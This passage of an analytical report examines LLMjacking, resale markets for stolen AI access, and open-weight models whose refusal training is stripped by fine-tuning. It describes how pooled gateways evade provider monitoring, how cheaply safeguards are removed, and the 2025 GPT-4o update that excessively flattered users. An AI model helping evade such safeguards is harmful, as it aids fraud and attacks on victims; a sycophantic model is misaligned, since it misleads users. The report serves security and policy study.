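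| What the attacker uses | Does refusal training act? | Do a provider's filters and monitoring act? | Who is best placed to notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen key to a hosted model | Yes | Yes, but under the victim's name | The provider, or the key's owner when the bill arrives |
| Hijacked gateway to a hosted model | Yes | Yes, but requests come from the victim's usual server | The gateway's owner |
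| Exposed server running an open-weight model | Yes, unless the owner installed a modified model | No, only any that the owner added | The server's owner |
| Attacker's own choice of open-weight model on the victim's machines | Only if the attacker chose an unmodified copy | No | The machines' owner or the cloud company |

Misuse is harder for the provider to detect through a hijacked gateway than with a stolen key. The provider may notice a thief using a stolen key from home because the requests come from an unexpected location, whereas requests through the victim's own gateway come from the usual place, mixed with normal traffic. Traffic from the agents that collected thousands of credentials in under six hours also looked legitimate because it came from the victim's own addresses.

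The owner of an exposed server is less able than an AI company to prevent misuse. An AI company has a usage policy and staff who look for abuse. A small business that runs a model to answer customers' questions may have neither, and may not know that outsiders can reach the model. Most of the practical remedies depend on these owners, who would have to protect their keys and put passwords on their servers.

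### How much of it there is

The published numbers suggest rapid growth, but most do not count successful thefts. Sysdig has reported a 376% rise in theft aimed at AI services. That percentage is hard to interpret without the starting number, because a rise from 100 cases to 476 and one from 10,000 to 47,600 are both 376%. A security company may also find more cases because it has gained customers, improved its detection or started looking for a crime it had ignored. The figure is reasonable evidence that Sysdig is seeing more of this activity, but not that the number of victims has risen by 376%.

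Counts from honeypots (decoy systems) are larger and even less indicative of the number of victims. Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* reports 35,000 "attack sessions" against decoys in December 2025 and January 2026, an average of 972 a day. By the end of January, about 60% of the traffic was reconnaissance. Enterprise Security Tech's *Attackers Are Quietly Mapping the AI Stack* reports more than 91,000 sessions on another set of decoys between October 2025 and January 2026. One of the two campaigns behind them was a systematic search for exposed AI servers. Symantec's decoy received more than 127,000 requests, mostly from people or programs looking for models, trying stolen keys or searching for exposed settings files.

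These totals cannot be added or compared to measure a trend, because some count sessions and others count requests, and they come from different decoys over different periods. One program that checks the same server every few minutes can produce thousands of entries without running a model. The counts do show that an exposed AI server is likely to attract strangers.

Mandiant's investigations are better evidence of actual harm, because each began with a break-in at a real organisation. But Muncaster says only that there were "multiple incidents" in 2026, which could mean a handful or several dozen. Google expects criminals to favour LLMjacking over cryptojacking in future. This is plausible, since stolen access to a model can run up a much larger bill in a day. However, Google sells both cloud services and help responding to break-ins, and it has published no count of victims to check the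 forecast against.

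## The market in resold model access

A stolen company key to a hosted model usually allows far more use than one person needs, so many thieves sell the access. Muncaster reports that Google's investigators have begun to see a division of labour. Some criminals break into companies to obtain access, while others run what Google calls "LLM Mixers", gateways that pool the stolen access and resell it. According to TechRadar, Google watched two separate groups coordinate in this way in one investigation.

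Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls these gateways transfer stations. It has handled cases in which attackers found a company's accidentally exposed key and had it working in a transfer station within minutes, so at least some of the handover is probably automatic.

Because the market is specialised, thieves can leave sales to resellers, who don't have to break into anything themselves, and buyers need neither skill. Morin writes that compromising AI infrastructure no longer takes any technical skill, because people can buy the result. That is true of getting access, but a buyer who wants to attack someone still has to know what to ask the model for.

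### What the buyer gets and what the provider sees

The buyer pays a monthly fee or pays by use, and receives the gateway's internet address and a key issued by the reseller. Ordinary software can send requests to that address much as it would to the real provider. The gateway forwards each request through one of the accounts in its pool and returns the answer. It also tracks each buyer's usage and hides where the requests came from.

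The provider sees only the pooled account. Antipov (2026) explains in *Полмиллиона запросов за 8 часов*, a Russian news report on Google's findings, that the cloud company attributes the use to the victim whose key the gateway presented. The buyer has no account with the provider, so the provider has no name, payment card or history for the buyer.

Sharing accounts through a gateway defeats monitoring of account histories because it mixes many buyers' requests in each account and spreads each buyer's requests over many accounts. Suppose a gateway distributes requests from 200 buyers evenly across 50 stolen accounts. A buyer who sends 100 requests while preparing a break-in leaves about two in each account, mixed with requests from the 199 other buyers. A filter still checks each request, and the model may still refuse it, but a system that looks for suspicious patterns over days would not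 find the pattern in any single account's history.

The provider may still notice that something is wrong with the account, for example from sudden jumps in requests, which Business Standard lists as a warning sign. But such signs don't show who asked for help with the break-in, so the provider can close the account without learning anything about the attacker.

Closing a hijacked account may hurt its owner more than the people buying access to it. OODA Loop's *Hackers are stealing Claude tokens from subscribers* describes a man whose Claude allowance kept shrinking on a day when he did no work. Anthropic agreed that something was wrong, suspended his paid account, cancelled his sessions and refunded £44.49. If a reseller was using the account, its customers would hardly have noticed the suspension, since a gateway can switch to the next account in the pool.

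The reseller can normally read buyers' requests as they pass through its gateway, so it could keep a fuller record of a buyer's activity than any provider has. An attacker who buys access has to trust another criminal not to keep such records, or not to let the police get them.

### The campaign of 35,000 sessions

The security company Pillar Security found the best-documented resale operation through its decoys, which recorded the 35,000 attack sessions mentioned earlier. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) divides the operation into three roles. A network of automated scanners looked for exposed servers, a second set of machines tested what the scanners found, and a marketplace sold access to models from more than 30 providers. The marketplace advertised on Discord and Telegram and took PayPal and cryptocurrency.

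Cohen and Fogel found that the testing machines shared infrastructure with the marketplace, which links the two fairly firmly. The link to the scanners is weaker, because although tests followed public scanning by two to eight hours on average, Cohen and Fogel accept that the operators may only have been reading publicly available scan results. The decoys recorded people looking for access and checking it, but they could not show a completed sale, and the evidence of resale comes from the marketplace itself.

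The fuller version of Cohen and Fogel's report attributes the 35,000 sessions to multiple attackers over 40 days, not just to this operation. A separate campaign carried out the reconnaissance that made up 60% of the traffic by late January. It targeted servers that connect models to a company's files and databases, and Cohen and Fogel think its operators were preparing to move deeper into networks. The daily average is also a little uncertain, because the report gives it as 972, but 35,000 sessions over 40 days would average 875.

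### Prices

Reported discounts range from 40% to 97%. The highest figure comes from Google research that John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, discussed with the Financial Times in September 2026. According to Long Yue's account of the interview, *黑客盯上AI“金矿”*, underground markets were selling access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at up to 97% off. The most expensive ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions cost up to $200 a month, which a 97% discount would reduce to $6. Some sellers also promised a free replacement if the provider banned the account.

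Okta, which sells login security, reports in *Inside the underground market for AI access* (2026) that discounts on resold access are sometimes 70% to 90%. The marketplace that Cohen and Fogel studied charged 40% to 60% less than the official price. The service in Google's November case advertised unlimited use for about $60 a month. Duggan's *Google Put Numbers on LLMjacking* (2026) puts the legitimate equivalent at $100 to $250, which implies a discount of 40% to 76%.

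| What was for sale | Discount from the official price | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Access to leading models, underground markets, September 2026 | Up to 97% | Google's researchers, in Long's account |
| AI access generally, September 2026 | Sometimes 70–90% | Okta |
| Unlimited plan at about $60 a month, November 2026 | 40–76%, calculated from Duggan's range | Google, in Duggan's account |
| Access through one marketplace, January 2026 | 40–60% | Cohen and Fogel |

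These figures are compatible because they are for different goods. "Up to 97%" is the largest discount found, so it is a poor guide to the usual price. A single stolen account should also be cheaper than a gateway subscription, since the account may stop working tomorrow, while the gateway can switch to another. A replacement guarantee moves that risk from the buyer to the seller. If a provider bans the account every week, a seller who charged $6 for a month has to supply about four accounts for that $6. Bans therefore still cost sellers money, even when they barely interrupt the customer.

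Google also found that the average price of an account doubled in 2026, according to Techzine's *Google: hackers built an attack campaign in six hours using AI*. Accounts could still be heavily discounted after that increase. One that rose from $3 to $6, for example, would be 97% cheaper than a $200 plan. The average may have risen because more people want stolen access, because providers have made accounts harder to get, or because sellers are offering more expensive plans than before. Techzine gives neither the starting price nor the mix of accounts, so the doubling is weak evidence for any one of these explanations.

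### Half a million calls

In Google's November case, which involved more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours, the $60-a-month service passed almost $1 million in costs to the victim. Antipov describes that figure as Google's estimate.

The calls averaged at least 17 a second over eight hours. One person typing could not send them that fast, but software agents or a gateway with many customers easily could. The bill was slightly under $1 million for slightly more than 500,000 calls, so each call cost at most $2 on average.

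The calls in Google's case would have been surprisingly expensive, each costing about 150 times as much as those billed to a small Polish taxi-dispatch company. In *$13,946 in unauthorized Gemini API charges* (2026), the company describes 1,041,183 unauthorised requests in 90 minutes, which works out at 1.3 cents each, although about a third of them failed. Unit 42 writes that transfer stations can make tens of millions of calls a day and run up hundreds of thousands of dollars in fees, which also suggests about a cent a call.

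Long requests to an expensive model could explain part of the difference. At the prices given earlier for Claude Fable 5, a request with 100,000 input tokens and 20,000 output tokens costs $2, and a coding agent that rereads a large program at every step can send requests of that size. But the bill may also include calls made outside those eight hours. Google gives $1 million as the total reached before access was cut off, and for a single day it reports only "more than $100,000". This suggests that the victim did not lose nearly all of the $1 million in one working day.

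It would take about 16,700 monthly fees of $60 to equal the victim's bill. Google has not published the number of subscribers, but unless the service had many thousands, the victim lost far more than the reseller earned. The price would make little sense if the reseller paid for its own use. One customer's fee covers 30 calls at $2 each, or about 4,600 at 1.3 cents, and an agent can quickly make that many. Duggan reports that Google thinks the service depends on stolen keys to make a profit. The service has also posted outage notices, which is consistent with its keys being repeatedly cancelled.

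So the victim pays for nearly everything the customers use unless the cloud company waives the charges, which it doesn't always seem willing to do. Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges* describes a small firm that was billed that amount for 48 hours of use and said paying it would bankrupt the firm. A Google representative's first reply suggested that the charges would stand. The Polish company says that Google's trust and safety staff flagged its project, but that the billing review found "no evidence of abuse". Both accounts come from the victims, and neither shows what they finally paid.

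Unit 42 and Okta, like Google, each mention a bill of almost $1 million. Two or all three of them may be describing the same incident, so these may not be separate losses. The size of the whole market is also unclear. Truesec, a Swedish security company, mentions an operation with software for reselling AI subscriptions on almost 33,000 internet addresses. This suggests a large business, but one address could serve a single customer or thousands.

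### Buyers who are not attackers

Many people who buy resold access do not intend harm. OpenAI does not offer its API in China, Russia or Iran, for example, and researchers there may still need its models for their work. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied the services that fill this gap, which they call shadow APIs. They first looked at papers from two leading AI conferences in 2024 and found 92 projects whose published code called language models, 21 of which used at least one unofficial service. They then searched other code for the addresses of these services, and eventually found 17 services used in 187 papers, 116 of which had passed peer review. Most of the papers' authors worked in places, such as China, where providers restrict access.

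Zhang and colleagues do not regard buying from such a service as misconduct in itself, given the prices and restrictions that researchers face. But the providers' terms forbid resale. Individuals who disclosed no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services, and four had closed by the time the paper appeared.

The study does not show that these services used stolen keys. A reseller could instead open accounts in a permitted country, pay for them and share them out. No company would then receive a surprise bill, but the provider would still be unable to tell who was sending the requests. Resellers of stolen access and resellers of paid access can use the same tools. Eleven of the 17 services ran on open-source gateway software, mostly one program and an offshoot of it, and according to Duggan's account of Google's report, a criminal used the offshoot.

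Other buyers may not know that they are paying for stolen access. In *Why Cheap Unlimited AI Is a Red Flag*, the security engineer Marc David (2026) reports seeing many offers of "unlimited premium AI" on Reddit for around $20 a month. Such an offer can look like an ordinary discount, and the model answers as usual. David advises buyers to be suspicious of any price far below the provider's own, but this test would miss a reseller who charged only slightly less.

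These buyers have only got around the provider's decision about whom to serve. They are not asking for harmful work, so by the definition used here they do not have capability without safeguards. Counting all resold calls as misuse would be a mistake, and nobody has published a breakdown of what buyers use them for. Muncaster describes the gateways' customers as criminals, which may fit customers of the underground shops that Google watches but does not fit the researchers in Zhang's study.

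Harmless customers of a resale service can still help attackers. Their fees keep the service running, and their requests make an attacker's requests harder to spot. A provider that shuts down the pooled accounts also cuts off people who used the service only because the model wasn't available in their country or because they believed an advertisement.

Buyers of both kinds may not get the model they paid for. Zhang and colleagues tested 24 models sold by three of the services, using questions designed to identify a model from its answers. Eleven failed, and three more differed substantially from the official version. On a test of medical knowledge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through the official API and about 37% through the unofficial services. Measured harmfulness also varied, from somewhat below the official model's score to nearly twice as high. The identification method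 is probabilistic, and they do not extend the result to the other 14 services. The assumption that a resold model's refusals stay intact holds if the gateway forwards requests to the advertised model. If it substitutes a cheaper one, the buyer gets that model's refusals and abilities instead, and an attacker may get less help than expected.

### Whether cheap access favours attackers

Hultquist argues that stolen and discounted access gives attackers an economic advantage, because they pay much less for computing power than defenders, who pay full price. In a November statement that Sugue quotes, he warned of "a deluge of cheap, autonomous attacks".

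Resold access costs less than the official price, but how much less depends heavily on which discount one uses. At 97% off, an attacker gets about 33 times as much model use per dollar as a defender who pays the official price, compared with only 1.7 to 2.5 times as much at 40% to 60% off. An attacker who steals access directly pays nothing for it, though the theft takes work.

The discount on resold access matters more to attackers when model use is a large share of an attack's cost. The extortionist described earlier, who sometimes demanded ransoms of more than $500,000, is unlikely to have been deterred by the price of a $200 subscription. For this sort of crime, the anonymity of resold access probably matters more than the discount.

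Hultquist's argument is stronger for attacks that usually fail. Suppose an automated attempt to break into a small business uses $2 worth of model time at the official price, one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, and a success brings in $500. The attacker spends $2,000 per success and loses money. A 50% discount lowers the cost to $1,000, which is still a loss, but a 97% discount lowers it to $60, which leaves a large profit. Deep discounts could therefore make a large class of attacks worthwhile, while the smaller discounts reported for some gateways might not.

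The comparison also assumes that defenders need as much model use as attackers do. They may sometimes need more, since a company has to check all its systems and an attacker needs only one way in. But a software maker that finds and fixes a flaw once can protect every customer who installs the update, whereas an attacker has to pay for each attempt. Defenders also get the model they ordered, without sudden outages, and can ask providers for versions with fewer restrictions on security work. Nobody has published figures comparing what each side spends on models and what it gets in return.

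Hultquist's reasoning is still sound for cheap, repeated attacks that need the strongest hosted models. Attackers who can manage with a weaker model already have a low-cost alternative, which is to download one and run it themselves.

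## Open-weight models on the attacker's own machines

An attacker who downloads an open-weight model needs no account, stolen key or reseller. The only safeguards left are those the developer trained into the weights, so protection depends on whether the attacker can remove them and on what the model can do without them.

### What publication leaves in place

A developer can enforce filters, monitor use and choose who uses a model only if it controls the computer running the model, so publishing the weights removes all three safeguards. The developer can publish a filter with the model, but whoever runs the model can leave the filter out.

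The developer also cannot withdraw an open-weight model after releasing it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases from 2025. When outside testers found that an update to the hosted model GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month.

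The same model can therefore look safer on its maker's website than on a private machine, where an attacker faces only the model's own refusals. Anzen Research, an independent auditor, tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 in two configurations and found that some kinds of bad behaviour were several times more common in one than in the other. It warned that filters affected the results and that some of the refusal figures partly measured the provider's behaviour.

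The remaining safeguard is the model's training to refuse harmful requests. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes safety training as the only protection that continues to apply after release. The framework was written for Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), the Chinese company that makes the GLM models. But anyone who holds the weights can undo this training too.

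### Why refusals come off and knowledge stays

A model acquires most of its knowledge, including languages, programming and chemistry, during pretraining, the long first phase of training. In a much shorter phase afterwards, the developer trains it to refuse certain requests. This second phase changes how the model responds to a question about chemistry without erasing its knowledge of chemistry, so removing the refusals takes far less work than teaching the subject.

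Tse and colleagues note that a company can accidentally weaken a model's refusals by training it further on ordinary, harmless data. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough further training can undo the safeguards of any model, so a defence can only make removing them harder. At present, removing them is not very hard. According to Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?*, researchers who studied the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 in April 2026 spent less than $500 on computing for their retraining test.

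Some recent open-weight models have few safeguards to remove. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that SaferAI, a non-profit organisation, gave Z.ai's GLM-5.2 a series of offensive hacking and sensitive biology tasks, and it refused none of them. The hosted model Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that safeguards hardly interfered with tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused, mainly when asked to take software apart to see how it works, but it did not keep refusing.

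### Testing a model with its refusals removed

A model that agrees to every request may still be useless to an attacker. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* defines "uplift" as what a model adds to the information people could gather from ordinary public sources, and notes that "confident nonsense carries no uplift". Developers and governments therefore need to know how well a model performs dangerous tasks once it no longer refuses them.

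OpenAI carried out the most detailed published test of this kind before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained a version of gpt-oss-120b that refused almost nothing and kept its general abilities. They then used OpenAI's most effective in-house methods to make it as good as possible at biology and hacking. They assumed an expert attacker with millions of dollars to spend on computing, who could improve an existing model but not build a comparable one from scratch.

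They compared the result with three Chinese open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's hosted model o3. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

On OpenAI's own biology tests, the retrained model beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the rest. It was generally the best of the open-weight models, although on most tests one of the others already scored about as well as the released gpt-oss. It answered written questions very well but was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even after extra training on that task. In separate tests with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points above DeepSeek's model.

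The extra training hardly improved the model's hacking. The original gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tasks, so removing refusals gained nothing. Most of the model's failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly, mishandling tools and giving up too early on promising approaches. No model, including o3, completed an attack on simulated networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 tries at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching public code for flaws on their own machine might accept that many tries, but one trying to stay unnoticed in a live network probably could not.

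Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to what people could do in biology and would not substantially advance the most dangerous abilities. OpenAI wanted to release the model, so it had an interest in this result. But it retrained only its own model and not its competitors', which made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was. The fairly small training sets and the basic tools available to the model may, however, have led OpenAI to underestimate the danger.

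The study is also sixteen months old, and models have improved a lot since then. In 2026, AISI tested models on a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which it thought would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with the hosted model Claude Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled. The simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. OpenAI used a different simulation, so the two results are not directly comparable. Overall, AISI put the two Chinese models four to seven months behind the best hosted ones.

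AISI then tested Kimi K3 jointly with CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. They compared it with hosted American models whose outer safeguards were switched off, so that the results would reflect ability. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that K3 scored 32% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, against 24% for GLM-5.2. On 41 tasks involving the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code, K3 never ran code of its own choosing, whereas the strongest comparison models did so on an average of 20. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work.

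*A Safe Path to Open Weights*, published in July, is the main Western assessment of 2026. It comes from Thinking Machines, the American company that makes the open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small, and describes tests by the company and four outside organisations, one of which looked at weapons and hacking. The company also trained versions of both models to comply with harmful requests. These versions gave no help with hacking or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons beyond what people could already get from downloadable open-weight models.

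Both companies mainly asked how much a release added to what was already available. This is a reasonable question about a single model, but the baseline rises with every release. Even if each new model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, the tenth could be much more dangerous than the first. Wallace and colleagues made this point about their own method and advised developers to consider absolute risk as well.

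The evidence on Chinese models is not quite comparable with OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, which the company retrained for hacking. AISI and CAISI are independent of the developers, but AISI did not retrain the models it tested in July for hacking. It also did not try to get the most out of them, and says it probably underestimated them slightly. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had published tests of deliberate retraining before release. Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, according to The Next Web. The framework it wrote with Concordia AI in November 2026 recommends testing models after deliberate retraining. It also describes how vetted security partners evaluated the next model, GLM-5.3, before Z.ai published the weights.

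### Training meant to survive tampering

Publishing a model's weights would be less risky if its refusals were very hard to remove. Researchers have tried many methods, together called tamper-resistant training, to prevent attackers from retraining a model to bring back what the developer suppressed. In some, the developer simulates an attack during training and adjusts the model until the attack fails. Others try to scramble the model's internal processing of a dangerous subject.

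Researchers usually measure this resistance in steps of further training. At each step, the model processes a batch of examples and its weights change slightly. Casper and colleagues found that the inventors of these methods often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples. When other researchers attacked the same methods, the best resisted only several hundred steps. The methods that lasted longer tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

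One reason for the difference is that each method trains the model against a narrow range of attacks, and an attacker can use one outside that range. Test results have also been hard to compare because they depend heavily on how the tester sets up the attack. *TamperBench* (2026) is an attempt to make such testing more systematic. Tse and colleagues warn that existing tests can make safeguards look more durable than they are.

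In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested circuit breaking, one of the strongest of these methods. It worked well at suppressing knowledge related to biological weapons as long as nobody changed the model. But further training on harmless, unrelated text quickly undid it, so a company that adapted the model for its own business could remove the protection without noticing.

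Even a much better defence might not delay an attacker for long, because, as Casper and colleagues point out, several thousand steps of training may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. To be a real obstacle, a defence has to require something that is harder for the attacker to get than computing time.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

A developer can instead try to keep the model from learning dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text from which they had removed material related to biological weapons. An attacker who removed a filtered model's refusals would get little dangerous knowledge from it, at least about biological weapons.

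The filter had two stages. A program first searched each document for words on a list and passed those that contained fewer than two, which was more than 90% of documents. A small language model then examined the rest and tried to separate dangerous material from ordinary biology. In the strictest version, O'Brien and colleagues skipped the second stage and removed everything the word list had caught, about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training the models.

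O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect using harmless public questions as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer on the original multiple-choice test gets 46% right, so scores on such tests can be misleading. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could guess from the options, and added a version in which the model never saw the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not lower their scores on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension.

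The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of text about the missing subject, more than ten times what earlier defences had withstood. Training on unrelated text did not bring out any knowledge of the subject, because the models had never learned it.

Ten thousand training steps is still not many, and took O'Brien and colleagues about 17 hours on two data-centre processors. They accept that an attacker who can manage a hundred steps can probably manage thousands, but they think good training material would be harder to get. The documents and questions they used had cost other researchers more than $200,000 to produce, and they estimate that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find expert help. Nobody has established how much the need for this material would slow down a serious group, and a government laboratory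 might already have it.

The filter also does not stop a model from using information supplied in a request. When O'Brien and colleagues included a relevant scientific text, the filtered models could answer questions about it. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences worked against further training and supplied text together. The model does contribute less when the text is supplied, since a person who can find the right paper can also read it.

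O'Brien and colleagues went further and taught the models false facts about the subject. This had no clear benefit and often raised the models' scores on the biology questions, perhaps because the false documents still made them more familiar with the vocabulary.

OpenAI had less success with a milder form of filtering, roughly halving the amount of text from several biology collections when it trained gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability trained on the full amount, and found that gpt-oss was no worse at biology than they would have expected without the reduction. But a fact that appears in a hundred documents still appears in about fifty after such a cut, so little can be concluded from this result about removing the material altogether. Casper and colleagues interpret it as a sign that the details of filtering matter.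 Developers seldom publish those details, which makes their results hard to compare.

By November 2026, Tse and colleagues regarded filtering as one of the most durable defences. In July, Thinking Machines had called it an open research question, because a capable model might be able to work out what the filter had removed. The experiments in *Deep Ignorance* cannot rule this out, because they used models with only 6.9 billion weights, trained on 550 billion tokens. Inkling has about 140 times as many weights and was trained on about 80 times as much data.

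### Why filtering suits biology better than hacking or fraud

Filtering training data works best when the dangerous ability depends on precise facts that appear in few documents. In much of biology, researchers had to discover such facts by experiment, such as which conditions a virus needs or why a laboratory procedure fails, and a model is unlikely to deduce them from general principles. If the developer removes the papers that report these facts, the model can still discuss most of biology.

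Hacking depends much more on skills that ordinary customers want. A model that can find and fix mistakes in software can also find mistakes to exploit, and a developer who removed everything that teaches this from the training data would have a poor programming assistant. Casper and colleagues list the overlap between attacking and defending computers among the unsolved problems for filtering. The model in the OpenAI study failed at hacking mainly because it handled time and tools badly, and developers are working hard to improve those abilities for all users.

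Filtering the training data probably works even less well against fraud. A scammer may want a friendly message in good Indonesian or a convincing login page, and neither requires rare knowledge. The developer could remove every description of a scam from the data, and the model would still be able to write persuasive letters.

Experiments with offensive text give some support to this distinction. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies in which researchers filtered toxic and otherwise harmful writing out of training data. The resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate than models trained on it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering can remove knowledge but not a general tendency, such as willingness to comply with a harmful request. If they are right, filtering, the most promising defence for open-weight models, would do little to prevent the crimes that AI providers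 report most often.

### What it takes to run a model privately

The largest open-weight models do not fit on an ordinary computer. The newsletter Import AI (2026) lists Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights. Willison's *Inkling* (2026) lists Inkling at 975 billion and Inkling-Small at 276 billion. The table shows roughly how much memory each model needs just to hold its weights at 16 bits per weight, a common uncompressed format, and at 4 bits, a common compressed one.

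| Model | Weights | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 5,600 GB | 1,400 GB |
| Inkling | 975 billion | 1,950 GB | 490 GB |
| Inkling-Small | 276 billion | 550 GB | 140 GB |
| A small model for home use | 8 billion | 16 GB | 4 GB |

A powerful gaming graphics card has about 24 to 32 GB of memory. Inkling uses only 41 billion of its weights for each token, which makes it faster but doesn't much reduce the storage it needs, since the next token may use different weights. These limits affect which models people choose to modify. 10a Labs found that 41% of the altered models and related files it catalogued had 3 to 8 billion weights, a size home computers can handle.

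Attackers can compress a model to run it on weaker hardware, but this only helps up to a point. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that the usual method replaces each weight with a less precise number, which takes less storage and computing. The rounding introduces small errors. Moderate compression usually does little damage, but severe compression makes a model noticeably worse. This probably matters most in long automated tasks, where one mistake affects everything after it. The largest models are too big for home computers even when compressed. At one bit per weight, Kimi K3 would still need 350 GB. An attacker with one good graphics card has to use a much smaller model, which may write acceptable phishing messages but is unlikely to manage a complicated break-in.

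Attackers who want a large model can rent computers, which need not be expensive. AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, one long attempt at a simulated attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5. However, these prices are for models that somebody else hosts, and a host can filter requests and close accounts. An attacker who installs the model on cloud machines avoids the host's filters but, unless the machines are hijacked, still needs an account and a way to pay, as a customer of a hosted model does. Cloud companies do not normally inspect what their customers' programs do, though.

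The skill an attacker needs depends on how much they want to change the model. Tse and colleagues distinguish four groups, from ordinary users who only run what they download to organisations with resources comparable to a developer's. Training a model to be better at biology, as OpenAI did, takes expertise that few criminals have. Removing refusals takes much less, and once one skilled person or team has published an altered copy, people with no knowledge of training can download it. They still need a computer that can run it, so small modified models spread much more widely than large ones.

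## The public supply of modified models

Nearly all the evidence about the supply of modified models comes from Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing AI models, where anyone can open an account and upload or download files. Three studies each found thousands of modified models there, but they defined and counted them differently.

### Three counts

10a Labs made the most recent count of modified models, using data from January 2024 to early March 2026. It searched Hugging Face for 55 terms, some of them Chinese or Japanese, and checked everything published by 15 accounts already known for publishing modified models. It found 17,727 candidate repositories, which are pages that each hold the files for one model or sometimes several versions of it. 10a Labs then used OpenAI's GPT-5 to sort the candidates into 3,471 original modified models, 8,164 compressed copies of modified models, 547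 blends of several models and 178 datasets. The remaining 30% were rejected as irrelevant.

That rejection rate suggests that a keyword search alone would return many ordinary models. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) relied mainly on such a search and found 8,608 repositories by September 2025. The search terms included "roleplay", so the total may include storytelling models that had not been modified to remove refusals.

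Many model descriptions on Hugging Face are incomplete, so Lin and colleagues, whose data run to July 2025, took a different approach. They built a network of 17,104 models and the datasets behind them, linking each to whatever it was made from. They labelled some models by hand and trained a program to infer the labels of the rest. For example, a model trained on a dataset full of harmful answers probably refuses little, even if its description doesn't mention refusals. The program identified 11,598 models as uncensored.

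Lin and colleagues also tested two simpler methods. On models with known labels, their program was right 99% of the time, compared with 85% for an AI model that read the descriptions and 74% for a keyword search. The simpler methods' error rates cast some doubt on the other two counts, although 10a Labs used a newer AI model, which was probably more accurate. 10a Labs did not have people check the sorting and did not measure its errors. The known labels in Lin's test came from descriptions and tags, so all three methods might do worse on models whose makers conceal what they did.

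Lin's total has a different problem because it includes models that never had safeguards as well as models whose safeguards someone removed. The three most downloaded models are ordinary releases from the French company Mistral, which account for almost a quarter of all downloads in the study.

| Study | Data up to | Method | Repositories | Compressed copies among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | Links between models and datasets | 11,598 | 8,647 |
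| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | Keyword search | 8,608 | About 47.5% |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | Keyword search and known accounts, sorted by AI | 12,360 | 8,164 |

The totals don't show a trend, since the methods differ and the studies must have counted many of the same repositories. They also overstate variety, because each compressed copy of a model adds a repository but no new abilities. Without the compressed copies, Lin's total falls to 2,951 and 10a Labs' to about 4,200, of which 3,471 are original models. A few thousand is therefore a better estimate of the number of different modified models than the 12,000 that the largest count suggests. However, all three studies miss private files and models with uninformative names.

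### How often the models comply

A model labelled "uncensored" may still refuse some requests. Lin and colleagues tested 84 of the models they had identified with 55 harmful requests each. The models answered 69% of the requests without a stock refusal phrase, compared with 23% for a group of models with safeguards. Compressed copies complied about as often as the models they came from.

Sokhansanj tested 20 modified models and five unmodified ones on 50 requests. The modified models complied with 80.0% of the requests on average and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. On requests such as writing a phishing script, compliance rose from almost zero to more than 75%. The number of weights made no consistent difference, and a model with 14 billion weights did better than many larger ones.

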